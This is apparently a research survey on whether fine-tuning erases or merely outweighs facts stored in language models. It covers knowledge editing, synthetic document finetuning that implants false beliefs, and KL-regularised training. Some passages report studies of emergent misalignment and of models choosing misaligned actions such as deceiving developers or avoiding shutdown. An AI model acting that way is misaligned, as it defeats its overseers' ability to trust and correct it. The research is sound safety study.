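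Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of models, editing methods and fine-tuning. In the worst case, they made 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, and LoRA fine-tuning cut the share that worked from 93% to 50%. With MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, the share in the same test fell only from 51% to 47%.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because of the condition that protects other facts. That condition, ΔK₀ = 0, confines the new fact to directions that ordinary text hardly uses. Later training can change the weights in those directions without worsening the model's predictions on the training text, so it can undo the edit.

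The two studies differ on where the damage happens. Wen and Zhang preserved edits by fine-tuning only layers well after the edited one. Cheng and colleagues lost more edits when they fine-tuned only the unedited layers than when they fine-tuned every layer. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers left the edited weights unchanged, so the edits stopped working without being overwritten.

Neither study tested SDF. Wen and Zhang suspect that edits fade because they come from a single phrasing and sit in a few layers, whereas pretraining presents a fact in many forms. SDF also presents its claims in many forms, so they might last longer.

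However, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found that varied training examples help a model retain earlier facts as it learns new ones. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the earlier facts at the end. With 24 varied examples per fact, it could answer 46%.

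They then varied how they taught the model one fact, and separately how they taught it the ten facts that followed. The model answered 44% to 48% of questions about the original fact when the later facts came with varied examples, but only 8% to 9% when they were repeated statements. How they had taught the original fact made no clear difference. If the same holds for SDF, its varied documents may do more to protect the model's other facts than to make the implanted claim last, and whether the claim lasts would depend mostly on what the developer trains the model on next.

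### What happened to 350°F

SDF can make a false claim hard to dislodge, but it may not erase the true one. As in the toy matrix, the model may still link cakes to 350°F but link them more strongly to 450°F.

Prompting is a useful control because it cannot erase anything. Prompted models did about as well as SDF models on generality, and the ordinary truth probe also classed the prompted models' implanted answers as true and the original answers as false, so neither result is evidence of erasure. The stricter probe does not provide that evidence either, because it tests whether the false claim looks different from real facts, not whether the model still stores the true one.

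The challenges are more relevant because they might prompt a model to give its old answer. They can show that the old knowledge survived, but not that it was erased. The gravity model's criticism of its own formula is good evidence that it still had the correct physics. When the Kansas model kept giving the false result, the true one may have been gone, or the challenge may have been too weak to bring it out. Qwen's mention of 350°F suggests that the old figure survived, although the synthetic documents may have mentioned it as a common mistake.

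Slocum and colleagues also found that models often dropped an implanted claim after a simulated web search returned a detailed, true account. This is weak evidence about memory because the search supplied the answer. A false account from the same search was about as effective at misleading a model that had never undergone SDF.

In one of their training experiments, they fine-tuned a model on conversations that asserted the false claims, under an instruction that the claims were false and that the model must pretend otherwise. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer held the claims. A model can therefore learn to give a false answer in one setting while keeping the true answer for others. Labelling the synthetic documents as false did not have this effect, and weakened the model's belief only in the egregious claims.

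Slocum and colleagues argue that SDF models are not just pretending to believe a claim, since an ordinary model told to pretend drops the claim when told to scrutinise its reasoning. That is a good argument against role-play, but a model that isn't pretending could still retain an old link while answering from a stronger new one.

A small adapter could either erase an old link or add a competing one, so its size does not show which it does. In the toy memory, erasing Milan's link to Italy means subtracting u(Italy)k(Milan)ᵀ, a product of one column and one row. An adapter with a single column in B and a single row in A could do that, or it could add a competing link to Greece. Slocum and colleagues found that adapters this small can implant claims if the training goes through the documents ten times.

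The word "belief" is also hard to apply to language models. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that they have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, similarly argue that it is about as hard to tell what a specially fine-tuned model believes as what any other model believes. It is easier to test the narrower question of whether the weights can still produce 350°F.

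Research on direct editing has come closest to such a test. Wen and Zhang found that the original answer rarely returned when a ROME edit faded, and concluded that ROME is good at erasing the old fact. In one case, GPT-2 XL gave Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 before the edit, with a probability of 26%. After they edited the answer to Apple, the model gave Apple a probability of 99%. Fine-tuning on unrelated text then made Intel the top answer, at 25%, and Microsoft was not among the top three.

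Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, reached the opposite conclusion using the same model and editing method. They made thousands of separate edits, such as changing Marie Curie's discovery from radium to krypton, and trained a single mask to undo them. The mask sets about 10% of the edited layer's weights to zero. On edits not used to train the mask, it made the model prefer the original answer to the edited one 82% of the time, and the model's top answer matched the unedited model's 77% of the time. Across three models and two editing methods, the mask reversed between 68% and 82% of such edits.

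One mask worked for so many different facts that it could not have contained the answers, so the model must still have stored them. Holmov and colleagues found that an edit adds an unusually strong signal, which later attention layers pick up instead of the original answer. Adversarial prompts can also sometimes make an edited model return to its original answer, which Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*.

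These results do not show that SDF also leaves the old answer in place. ROME changes a single layer, so it leaves any trace of the fact in other layers intact. SDF trains on millions of tokens and can change more than one layer, so it has more opportunity to weaken the old link. Running a search like Holmov and colleagues' on the cake model could show whether 350°F is still there.

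## The case that fine-tuning re-weights a mixture of answers

The third main view of fine-tuning is that pretraining on writers who disagree leaves a language model with a mixture of answers to most questions, and later training changes the probabilities of those answers. For example, a model trained to give 450°F as the temperature for a cake may still assign some probability to 350°F.

This view follows mathematically from the training objectives used in preference training and reinforcement learning. The argument for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is looser and concerns which kind of writer the model is imitating.

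### Old probability times reward

Suppose a developer gives a model a reward of 1 for supporting a policy and 0 for any other reply. The model that earns the most reward supports the policy every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfectly accurate reward would cause it. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. Write π₀(y) for the reference model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) for the trained model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

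J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the trained model puts more probability on answers that were unlikely under the reference model. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the maximum in a few lines. The probabilities have to sum to one, so the derivation adds a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

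r(y) − β (log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Dividing by β and rearranging, log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives the central formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Each answer's new probability is its old probability times a factor that depends only on the answer's reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that no other set of probabilities does as well.

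Suppose the reference model supports the policy 30% of the time, stays neutral 50% of the time and opposes it 20% of the time. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) sorts models' replies into these three stances to measure how training shifts them. With β at 0.5, the factor for support is exp(2), or about 7.39, and the factor for the other two is 1. The weight on support becomes 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.22, which brings the total to 2.92. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.76 for support, 0.17 for neutrality and 0.07 for opposition.

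| | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| β = 1 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

Neutral replies remain exactly 2.5 times as common as opposed ones in every row (before rounding), because both earn the same reward. With β at 0.5, the best model scores 0.76 in reward minus 0.22 in penalty, or about 0.54. A model that always supported the policy would score 0.40, and an unchanged model would score 0.30.

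Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The trained model's 76% support therefore depends on both the original 30% and the reward, which is one reason that level of support is hard to trace to particular training data.

Several training methods have this same target. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) explains that PPO and GRPO move towards it step by step by sampling answers, while DPO fits the model to the formula directly. Developers can also train in several rounds, using each round's result as the reference for the next. The factors then multiply, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds at β therefore have the same ideal result as one round at β/k. In the example,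 a second round would raise support from 76% to 96%.

### Rare answers and missing ones

An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that the softmax in an ordinary language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but in practice an answer may still be too rare for training to find.

The formula can make a very rare answer dominant. If an answer starts with a probability of one in a million and is the only one to earn a reward of 1, a β of 0.05 multiplies its odds by about 485 million and raises its probability to 99.8%. But a training run that samples eight answers at a time would need about 125,000 groups, on average, to produce that answer once. The answer can't be rewarded until it appears, though training on other questions might make it more common. A stronger penalty makes this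 harder. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves variety but holds back correct answers to which the base model gave a low probability.

Wu and colleagues looked for both effects by sampling answers, sometimes thousands per question, from models before and after reinforcement learning. On a hard graph-colouring task, one model's accuracy in a single attempt rose from 12% to 96%. Given 2,048 attempts, both versions solved every question, so the right answers were already in the mixture and training made them common. Across six comparisons covering maths, code, logic and factual questions, at most 2% of the problems the trained model solved were ones the original model had not solved.

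One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model could solve. The formula does not predict these losses, because if every correct answer to a question earns the same reward and wrong answers earn nothing, the chance of answering correctly can only rise. The model was tested on questions it wasn't trained on, so some losses may come from changes that generalised badly. Others probably arise because real training does not reach the result the formula describes.

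### How training misses the target

As β approaches zero, the ideal model becomes the base model with the wrong answers filtered out. Dymetman gives a toy case with five answers, three of which are correct and start with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%. In the ideal result, these become 20%, 44% and 36%, which keeps their proportions the same. A real network may be unable to produce exactly those numbers. Suppose it can either stay close to the ideal proportions and answer correctly 93% of the time, or answer correctly 98% of the time by putting 88% on a single answer. Once β falls below about 0.06, the second option scores better on the objective, although it leaves only 10% for the other two correct answers combined.

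Matrenok and colleagues note that some recent methods drop the KL penalty. Without it, a model that gives all the correct answers in their old proportions gets the same reward as a model that repeats one of them, so which one results depends on the course of training.

Even when developers include a penalty, the software may not apply it as intended. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of estimating the KL term and adding it to training. Only one gave the correct gradient on average, and it was not the one common in GRPO software. Another produced a penalty that, on average, had no effect on the weights. When they trained 7- and 8-billion-weight models on maths, the correct version led to better results both on maths and on science questions outside the training data.

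The penalty may also matter less than how long training lasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit KL penalty produced no more true reward than stopping training early at the same distance from the original model. So a model trained without a penalty can still stay close to its starting mixture, but it won't necessarily keep the proportions in the formula.

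### Which writer is the model imitating?

SFT has no reward to put into the formula, yet a few thousand example responses can change answers on subjects they never mention. One explanation is that the model implicitly infers what kind of text it is continuing, and that SFT changes this inference. If z stands for a kind of writer or task, the probability of answer y to question x is

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) P(y | x, z)

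where the sum runs over the possible values of z. The model's answer is an average of what each kind of writer would say, weighted by how likely that writer is.

The model that gives Sydney 45% and Canberra 40% as the capital of Australia might have learned from both careful and careless writers. Careful writers would answer Canberra 75% of the time and Sydney 10%, while careless writers would answer Canberra 5% of the time and Sydney 80%. Weighting the two groups equally produces the model's actual probabilities. If SFT on carefully written replies about cooking and tax raised the careful writers' weight to 90%, Canberra would rise to 68% and Sydney would fall to 17%, even though no fine-tuning example mentioned Australia and the percentages within each group stayed the same. A prompt that looked like a careless forum post could shift the weights back.

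*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives a formula of this kind for a model that infers a task from its prompt, and proves that a transformer can compute it. The proof does not show that training produces a transformer that does so, and extending the idea to SFT also requires assuming that fine-tuning mainly changes the weights on z.

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the same reasoning to characters in *The Persona Selection Model*. A base model can continue text by many real people and fictional characters, and post-training refines one of these, the assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. They cite a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then also said that the United States has 38 states. A shift towards nineteenth-century writers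 explains this better than the model losing the fact that there are 50, since the training was about birds.

They also discuss emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code does not have this broad effect if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. We can infer little about a character's intentions from insecure code it was asked to write.

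*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of internal directions, present before fine-tuning, that carry this kind of misalignment. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the harmful fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. These results are hard to explain if the fine-tuning data created the behaviour from nothing.

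Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on instruction–response pairs derived from the same content did. This fits persona selection if a document is evidence about its own author and a response is evidence about the assistant.

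However, re-weighting may be only part of what fine-tuning does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that persona selection does not predict how coherent the resulting character will be. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their own account is, and warn that current tools may find characters left over from pretraining more easily than anything post-training built from scratch.

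### How much of the earlier mixture survives

If fine-tuning only re-weights a mixture of answers, tendencies from pretraining should still show through. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that they do, and that further fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretraining behaviour, which they call elasticity. In one experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe replies started out safer but deteriorated faster, and then levelled off. The early drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

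But training on unsafe replies teaches unsafe behaviour directly, so the drop may not be a return to pretraining. Unrelated training data would have made a cleaner test. Ji and colleagues also offer a theory in which a model compresses all its training data together, and a disturbance harms its fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. On that theory, the fit to the pretraining data suffers less because that dataset is so much larger. But the theory assumes the model trains on all the datasets at once. In practice fine-tuning comes last, and recent training can have an outsized effect.

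In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test by changing the pretraining. They trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. About 1% of one model's data was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. For another model, they added documents about AI systems behaving badly. They then asked each model to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

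The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the positive documents and 51% for the model trained with the negative ones. The positive documents still cut the rate from 40% to 6% on questions from textbooks that had not been used to write any documents.

All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's data. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model now chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with the positive documents 9%. Fine-tuning on over two million conversations had not removed a difference created by 1% of pretraining. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training had most of the same effect.

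The result for the model pretrained with the negative documents is harder to explain. It was the most misaligned model before post-training, but afterwards it was less misaligned than the ordinary model. If post-training had multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by the same factor in every model, their order could not have changed. Tice and colleagues suggest that including more bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, pretraining affects both the mixture a model starts with and how the model responds to later training.

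Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which leading developers now use heavily. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this with three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on positive documents from Tice and colleagues and another on negative ones, using 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens. The third version skipped this step. All three then had SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

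On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the versions with positive and negative documents mostly behaved similarly, and both did as well as or better than the version with no documents. The version with negative documents did best on one test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, the versions did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply have made the subject of AI alignment more prominent.

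The two studies agree on the multiple-choice questions they share, so they conflict less than they seem to. Tice and colleagues didn't test realistic conversations or agents, where their models might have shown the same fading. The evidence supports the view that models keep tendencies close to what the earlier documents described, but not that a general disposition lasts through every later stage. The evidence is also about behaviour, and a fact such as 350°F might fade faster or more slowly.

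### The same probabilities from different weights

Even where the formula predicts a model's answers perfectly, it doesn't describe how the model stores information. In the policy example, support rises from 30% to 76% if training adds 2 to its score before the softmax and leaves the other scores alone. Subtracting 2 from the scores for neutral and oppose instead gives the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

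In the toy memory, adding to the score for support would strengthen only the link between the policy and support. Subtracting from the other two scores would weaken the links to both alternatives. A shift towards writers who favour the policy could produce the same 76% without changing any link between the policy and a stance. Repeating the same question would not show which of these changes had happened.

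## How to tell a lost fact from one that is not expressed

A wrong answer does not show whether a model lacks the fact. In the toy memory, the model can output Greece as Milan's country either because training removed the link to Italy or because it strengthened the link to Greece. To tell the two apart, researchers look for conditions under which the model gives the right answer again. If they find such conditions, the weights still held something about the fact, provided the test did not reveal the answer. If they don't, the fact may be gone, or they may not have tried the right conditions.

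### Asking in the original context

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model which well-known band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. A model that gets this wrong may never have learned the fact. Or it may have learned it from sentences that mention Oasis before the club, and be able to say where Oasis played its first concert but not which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk. Researchers call this second problem the reversal curse.

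Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things in the order in which the article mentions them. A direct question names the first and asks for the second (where did Oasis play their first gig?), and a reverse question does the opposite. Each model answered every question eight times. The question's grade is the share of correct answers among those that a grading model could mark as right or wrong:

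g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model "encodes" a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that recreate the original context. In the first, the model continues the article from just before the answer. In the second, it reads the same passage with a question in place of the last sentence. The second task is included because post-trained models don't always continue a document as intended.

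A model "knows" a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions (the direct and reverse questions, each in two phrasings). This is a strict test of expression, whereas encoding is a lenient test of storage. Calderon and colleagues measured knowing both with and without "thinking", the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but measured encoding only without it.

These definitions sort facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the 13 models tested.

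| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encodes the fact and knows it without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Encodes it but knows it only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Encodes it but does not know it even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | Neither encodes nor knows it | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
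| Inference without encoding | Does not encode it but knows it with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about a quarter to a third, so most of their errors were on facts they had stored. The gap between encoding and recall was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those. For the least-viewed fifth, it encoded 94.5% and directly recalled only 63.3% of those.

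Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after success on all four questions. GPT-5 could answer the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and the reverse questions for 74%, but both for only about 65%. Someone who asks only where Oasis first played will therefore see fewer failures than they would expect from the headline figure.

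Rephrasing made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, so rephrasing a question that a model got wrong is a weak test of whether the fact is stored. Restoring the original passage or reversing the question is more informative.

The passage might also help a model guess. A passage that links Oasis to Manchester could lead a model to guess a well-known Manchester club, even if the model had never stored where the band first played. Calderon and colleagues had a language model filter out answers that were easy to guess, but this relies on that model's judgement. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't let a weak model guess most answers. A stronger model could guess better, so the cleanest control would be a capable model that had never seen the articles.

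### Sampling many answers and scoring candidates

Another test is to ask the same question many times and see whether the right answer ever appears. A single success proves little when there are few possible answers. If a model picked at random among 200 countries, 1,000 attempts would include the right one more than 99% of the time. The frequency of the right answer is better evidence. SLiCK uses this frequency to grade how well a model knows a fact before fine-tuning.

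Even 1,000 wrong answers do not prove that a model has lost a fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The questions asked for someone's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or a book's author. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the sampled answers by hand and checked whether the model could still pick it out.

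They measure knowledge by comparing each right answer on the list with each wrong one:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all such pairs

K is 1 if every right answer outscores every wrong one. The score can be the probability that the model would write the answer, or the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The list had two right and four wrong answers, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer had the higher probability in three of them. When asked to judge each answer, the model gave "Volvo Buses" a 98% chance of being true, but it gave "BMW Group" the same.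 Ranking the answers by these judgments raised K from three out of eight to five out of eight.

Scoring can reveal an answer that another narrowly outweighs, such as Italy at 45% in the toy memory. It is less useful if the question no longer activates the old link, because the right answer may then score no better than a random one. The result also depends on which answers are on the list. If the list had contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all the methods would have given similar rankings.

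A list of possible answers can also make the task easier. Calderon and colleagues found that most models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but no worse in multiple choice. They conclude that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. Another explanation is that a model asked which band first played at a given place can see "Oasis" among the options and check where Oasis first played, which requires only the forward link.

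### Reading internal states with a probe

A probe can score candidate answers using the model's internal activations instead of its output. Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the Volvo question, the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. Its average K across the three models was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based score's. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

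For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model had also not produced the right answer in any other wording and the answer's probability was below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. However, the ranking came from the probe, and the model had no evident way to use it when answering.

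*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) summarises the classic objection that a probe can do well by fitting its own training data, without finding anything the model represents. Gekhman and colleagues used a simple probe and kept the test facts out of its training data, so it can't have memorised who makes the Volvo B58. They also trained it mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, so that it would learn what a known answer looks like inside the model. The probe might still have learned a shortcut, such as that a product's name often contains its manufacturer's name.

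Another problem is that probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly may only be detecting that a question is hard. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried to predict one model's mistakes from a different model's internal states. For two of the three models tested, this worked about as well on factual questions as using the model's own states. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing about 80% of the time. On the questions where they disagreed, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5%, so they did contain some information about its memory that the other model's states lacked.

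Other comparisons also find small gains from using internal states. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), internal states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, a difference within the noise. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal states to signals from the output raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

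The case for hidden knowledge is stronger than these results might suggest. Gekhman and colleagues compared candidate answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot explain why one answer ranks above another. But repeating their test with another model's internal states would show how much of the result depends on the tested model's own memory.

A probe may also detect something other than truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) find that internal states mainly reflect whether the model has recalled something. When it recalls a wrong association, its states can look much like those behind a correct answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) find that signals of truthfulness carry over only between tasks that need similar skills. A probe that works on questions about book authors may therefore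 fail on questions about medical facts.

### Supplying the first token

If a model has stored an answer but starts with the wrong word, giving it the right first word may be enough for it to answer correctly. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested this on 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion weights. They inserted the first token of the correct answer into the model's reply and let the model continue. On three sets of English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Inserting a random first token instead made every model less accurate.

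The cue worked best when the model already ranked the correct first token highly. It corrected about two-thirds of errors in which that token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third of those in which it had ranked below the top thousand. In the first group, another answer seems to have outweighed the correct one.

But a cue can also help a model guess an answer it doesn't know. Sok and colleagues point out that a model given "P" as the first letter of the 1900 Olympics host city could guess Paris. Similarly, "Board" would be a strong hint about where Oasis first played.

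To separate memory from guessing, researchers paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities. They gave the model each question twice, once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer. They used questions for which the correct token was not among the model's likely first choices, and matched the two tokens for how probable the model found them. A model that used the token only to guess should continue with similar confidence after either token. But the four models tested were more confident after the correct one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

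That is good evidence that models recognise some answers they do not produce. But it does not reliably show whether a model knows a particular fact, because the wrong start produced equal or greater confidence in at least a third of cases. The models also changed their original answers about as often after the wrong start as after the right one, so a changed answer alone does not show recall.

### Letting the model reason first

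Thinking let the models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but did not know directly. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations, using Oasis as an example.

Thinking might just make answers more varied, so that a model that gave the wrong venue eight times out of eight now gets it right twice. It might let the model infer the answer from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and the Boardwalk hosted new bands there. Or recalling details of the band's early days might help the model retrieve a venue it had already stored.

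More variety can't be the main explanation for the models trained to think, because thinking also made them more likely to answer correctly nearly every time. The Gemma 3 models with 4 billion or more weights were only prompted to reason step by step. This made them more likely to answer correctly at least once, but less consistent.

Inference is harder to rule out. Thinking recovered at most about 20% of the facts that a model did not encode, which suggests that thinking mostly retrieves stored answers. However, a model that has stored where Oasis first played has probably also stored more about Manchester's clubs, so it has more facts from which to infer the answer.

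Some of the gain does not depend on what the model writes. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model still answered more accurately than with no reasoning, scoring 26.2% against 20.6% on one set of questions and 55.4% against 45.7% on another. The filler contains no facts about Manchester, so the model could not have followed a written chain of clues. It may have used the extra computation to retrieve the answer or to infer it internally.

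But filler never helped as much as real reasoning. The researchers also extracted the facts the model recalled while reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. Supplying the remaining facts with reasoning switched off restored most of the benefit. Related facts can help a model recall the answer, but they can also help it guess. Invented facts can mislead it, since reasoning that contained them was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

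How much a model recalls by reasoning also depends on its training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that models do not by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, but that reinforcement learning can teach them to. A model that recalls more after such training may only have become better at finding facts it had already stored.

### Following a fact through later training

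Calderon, Gekhman, Sok and their colleagues all tested finished models and did not compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether fine-tuning made a fact harder to recall or whether it was already hard to recall after pretraining. GPT-5's failures, for example, could have arisen at either stage. To find out, researchers would have to run the same tests on both versions, including a completion task that suits the base model and a question that suits the tuned one.

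Smaller experiments have followed invented facts through further training. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model a series of such facts and tracked the probability of a standard sentence stating each one. For facts that the model had learned from repeated statements but could no longer answer any questions about, these sentences kept about 69% of their original rise in log-probability. About 69% of the answers to the failed questions gave the newest fact instead. This suggests that the older facts had left a trace, but a model can still find a sentence more likely as a string of words without being able to use it to answer a question.

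Another test is how quickly a model relearns a fact. If the fact is completely lost, relearning it should take as long as learning it the first time. Names and answers the model has seen before may be easier to learn anyway, so the comparison needs to control for familiarity. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhe Zhou (2026) taught invented facts to three versions of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. One version learned the correct link between a subject and its answer, another saw the same names and answers but never the link, and the third learned a wrong answer to the same question.

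All three versions then trained on the same stream of new facts before Zhou taught them the correct answers. The version that had once learned the link improved faster than the version that had seen only the names and answers. Having learned a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning facts the model had never seen. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a related method that may help locate such traces by swapping layers between speech models to find which layers speed up the relearning of an earlier language.

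But Zhou's model had only partly forgotten the facts. Before relearning began, the odds it gave the right answers were still about 1.5 times those of the version that had never learned the links. An advantage remained after statistical adjustment for that head start, but the experiment did not test facts that had disappeared completely from the model's answers. Zhou tried to remove the remaining difference by training on wrong answers at a higher learning rate. This nearly worked, but it also ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

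## What happens when fine-tuning teaches unfamiliar facts

Teaching a model new facts can make it worse at recalling old ones, even when the two do not conflict, as happened with Milan and Bergadena in the toy memory. To measure this loss in a real model, researchers need to know what it could recall before fine-tuning. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called SLiCK, which several later experiments have adopted.

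### Four grades of knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues asked the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, each question under ten different prompts. Each prompt included four solved questions of the same kind. For every prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four grades.

| Grade | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of facts | Example |
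|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right under every prompt | Not considered | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Right under some prompts | Not considered | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

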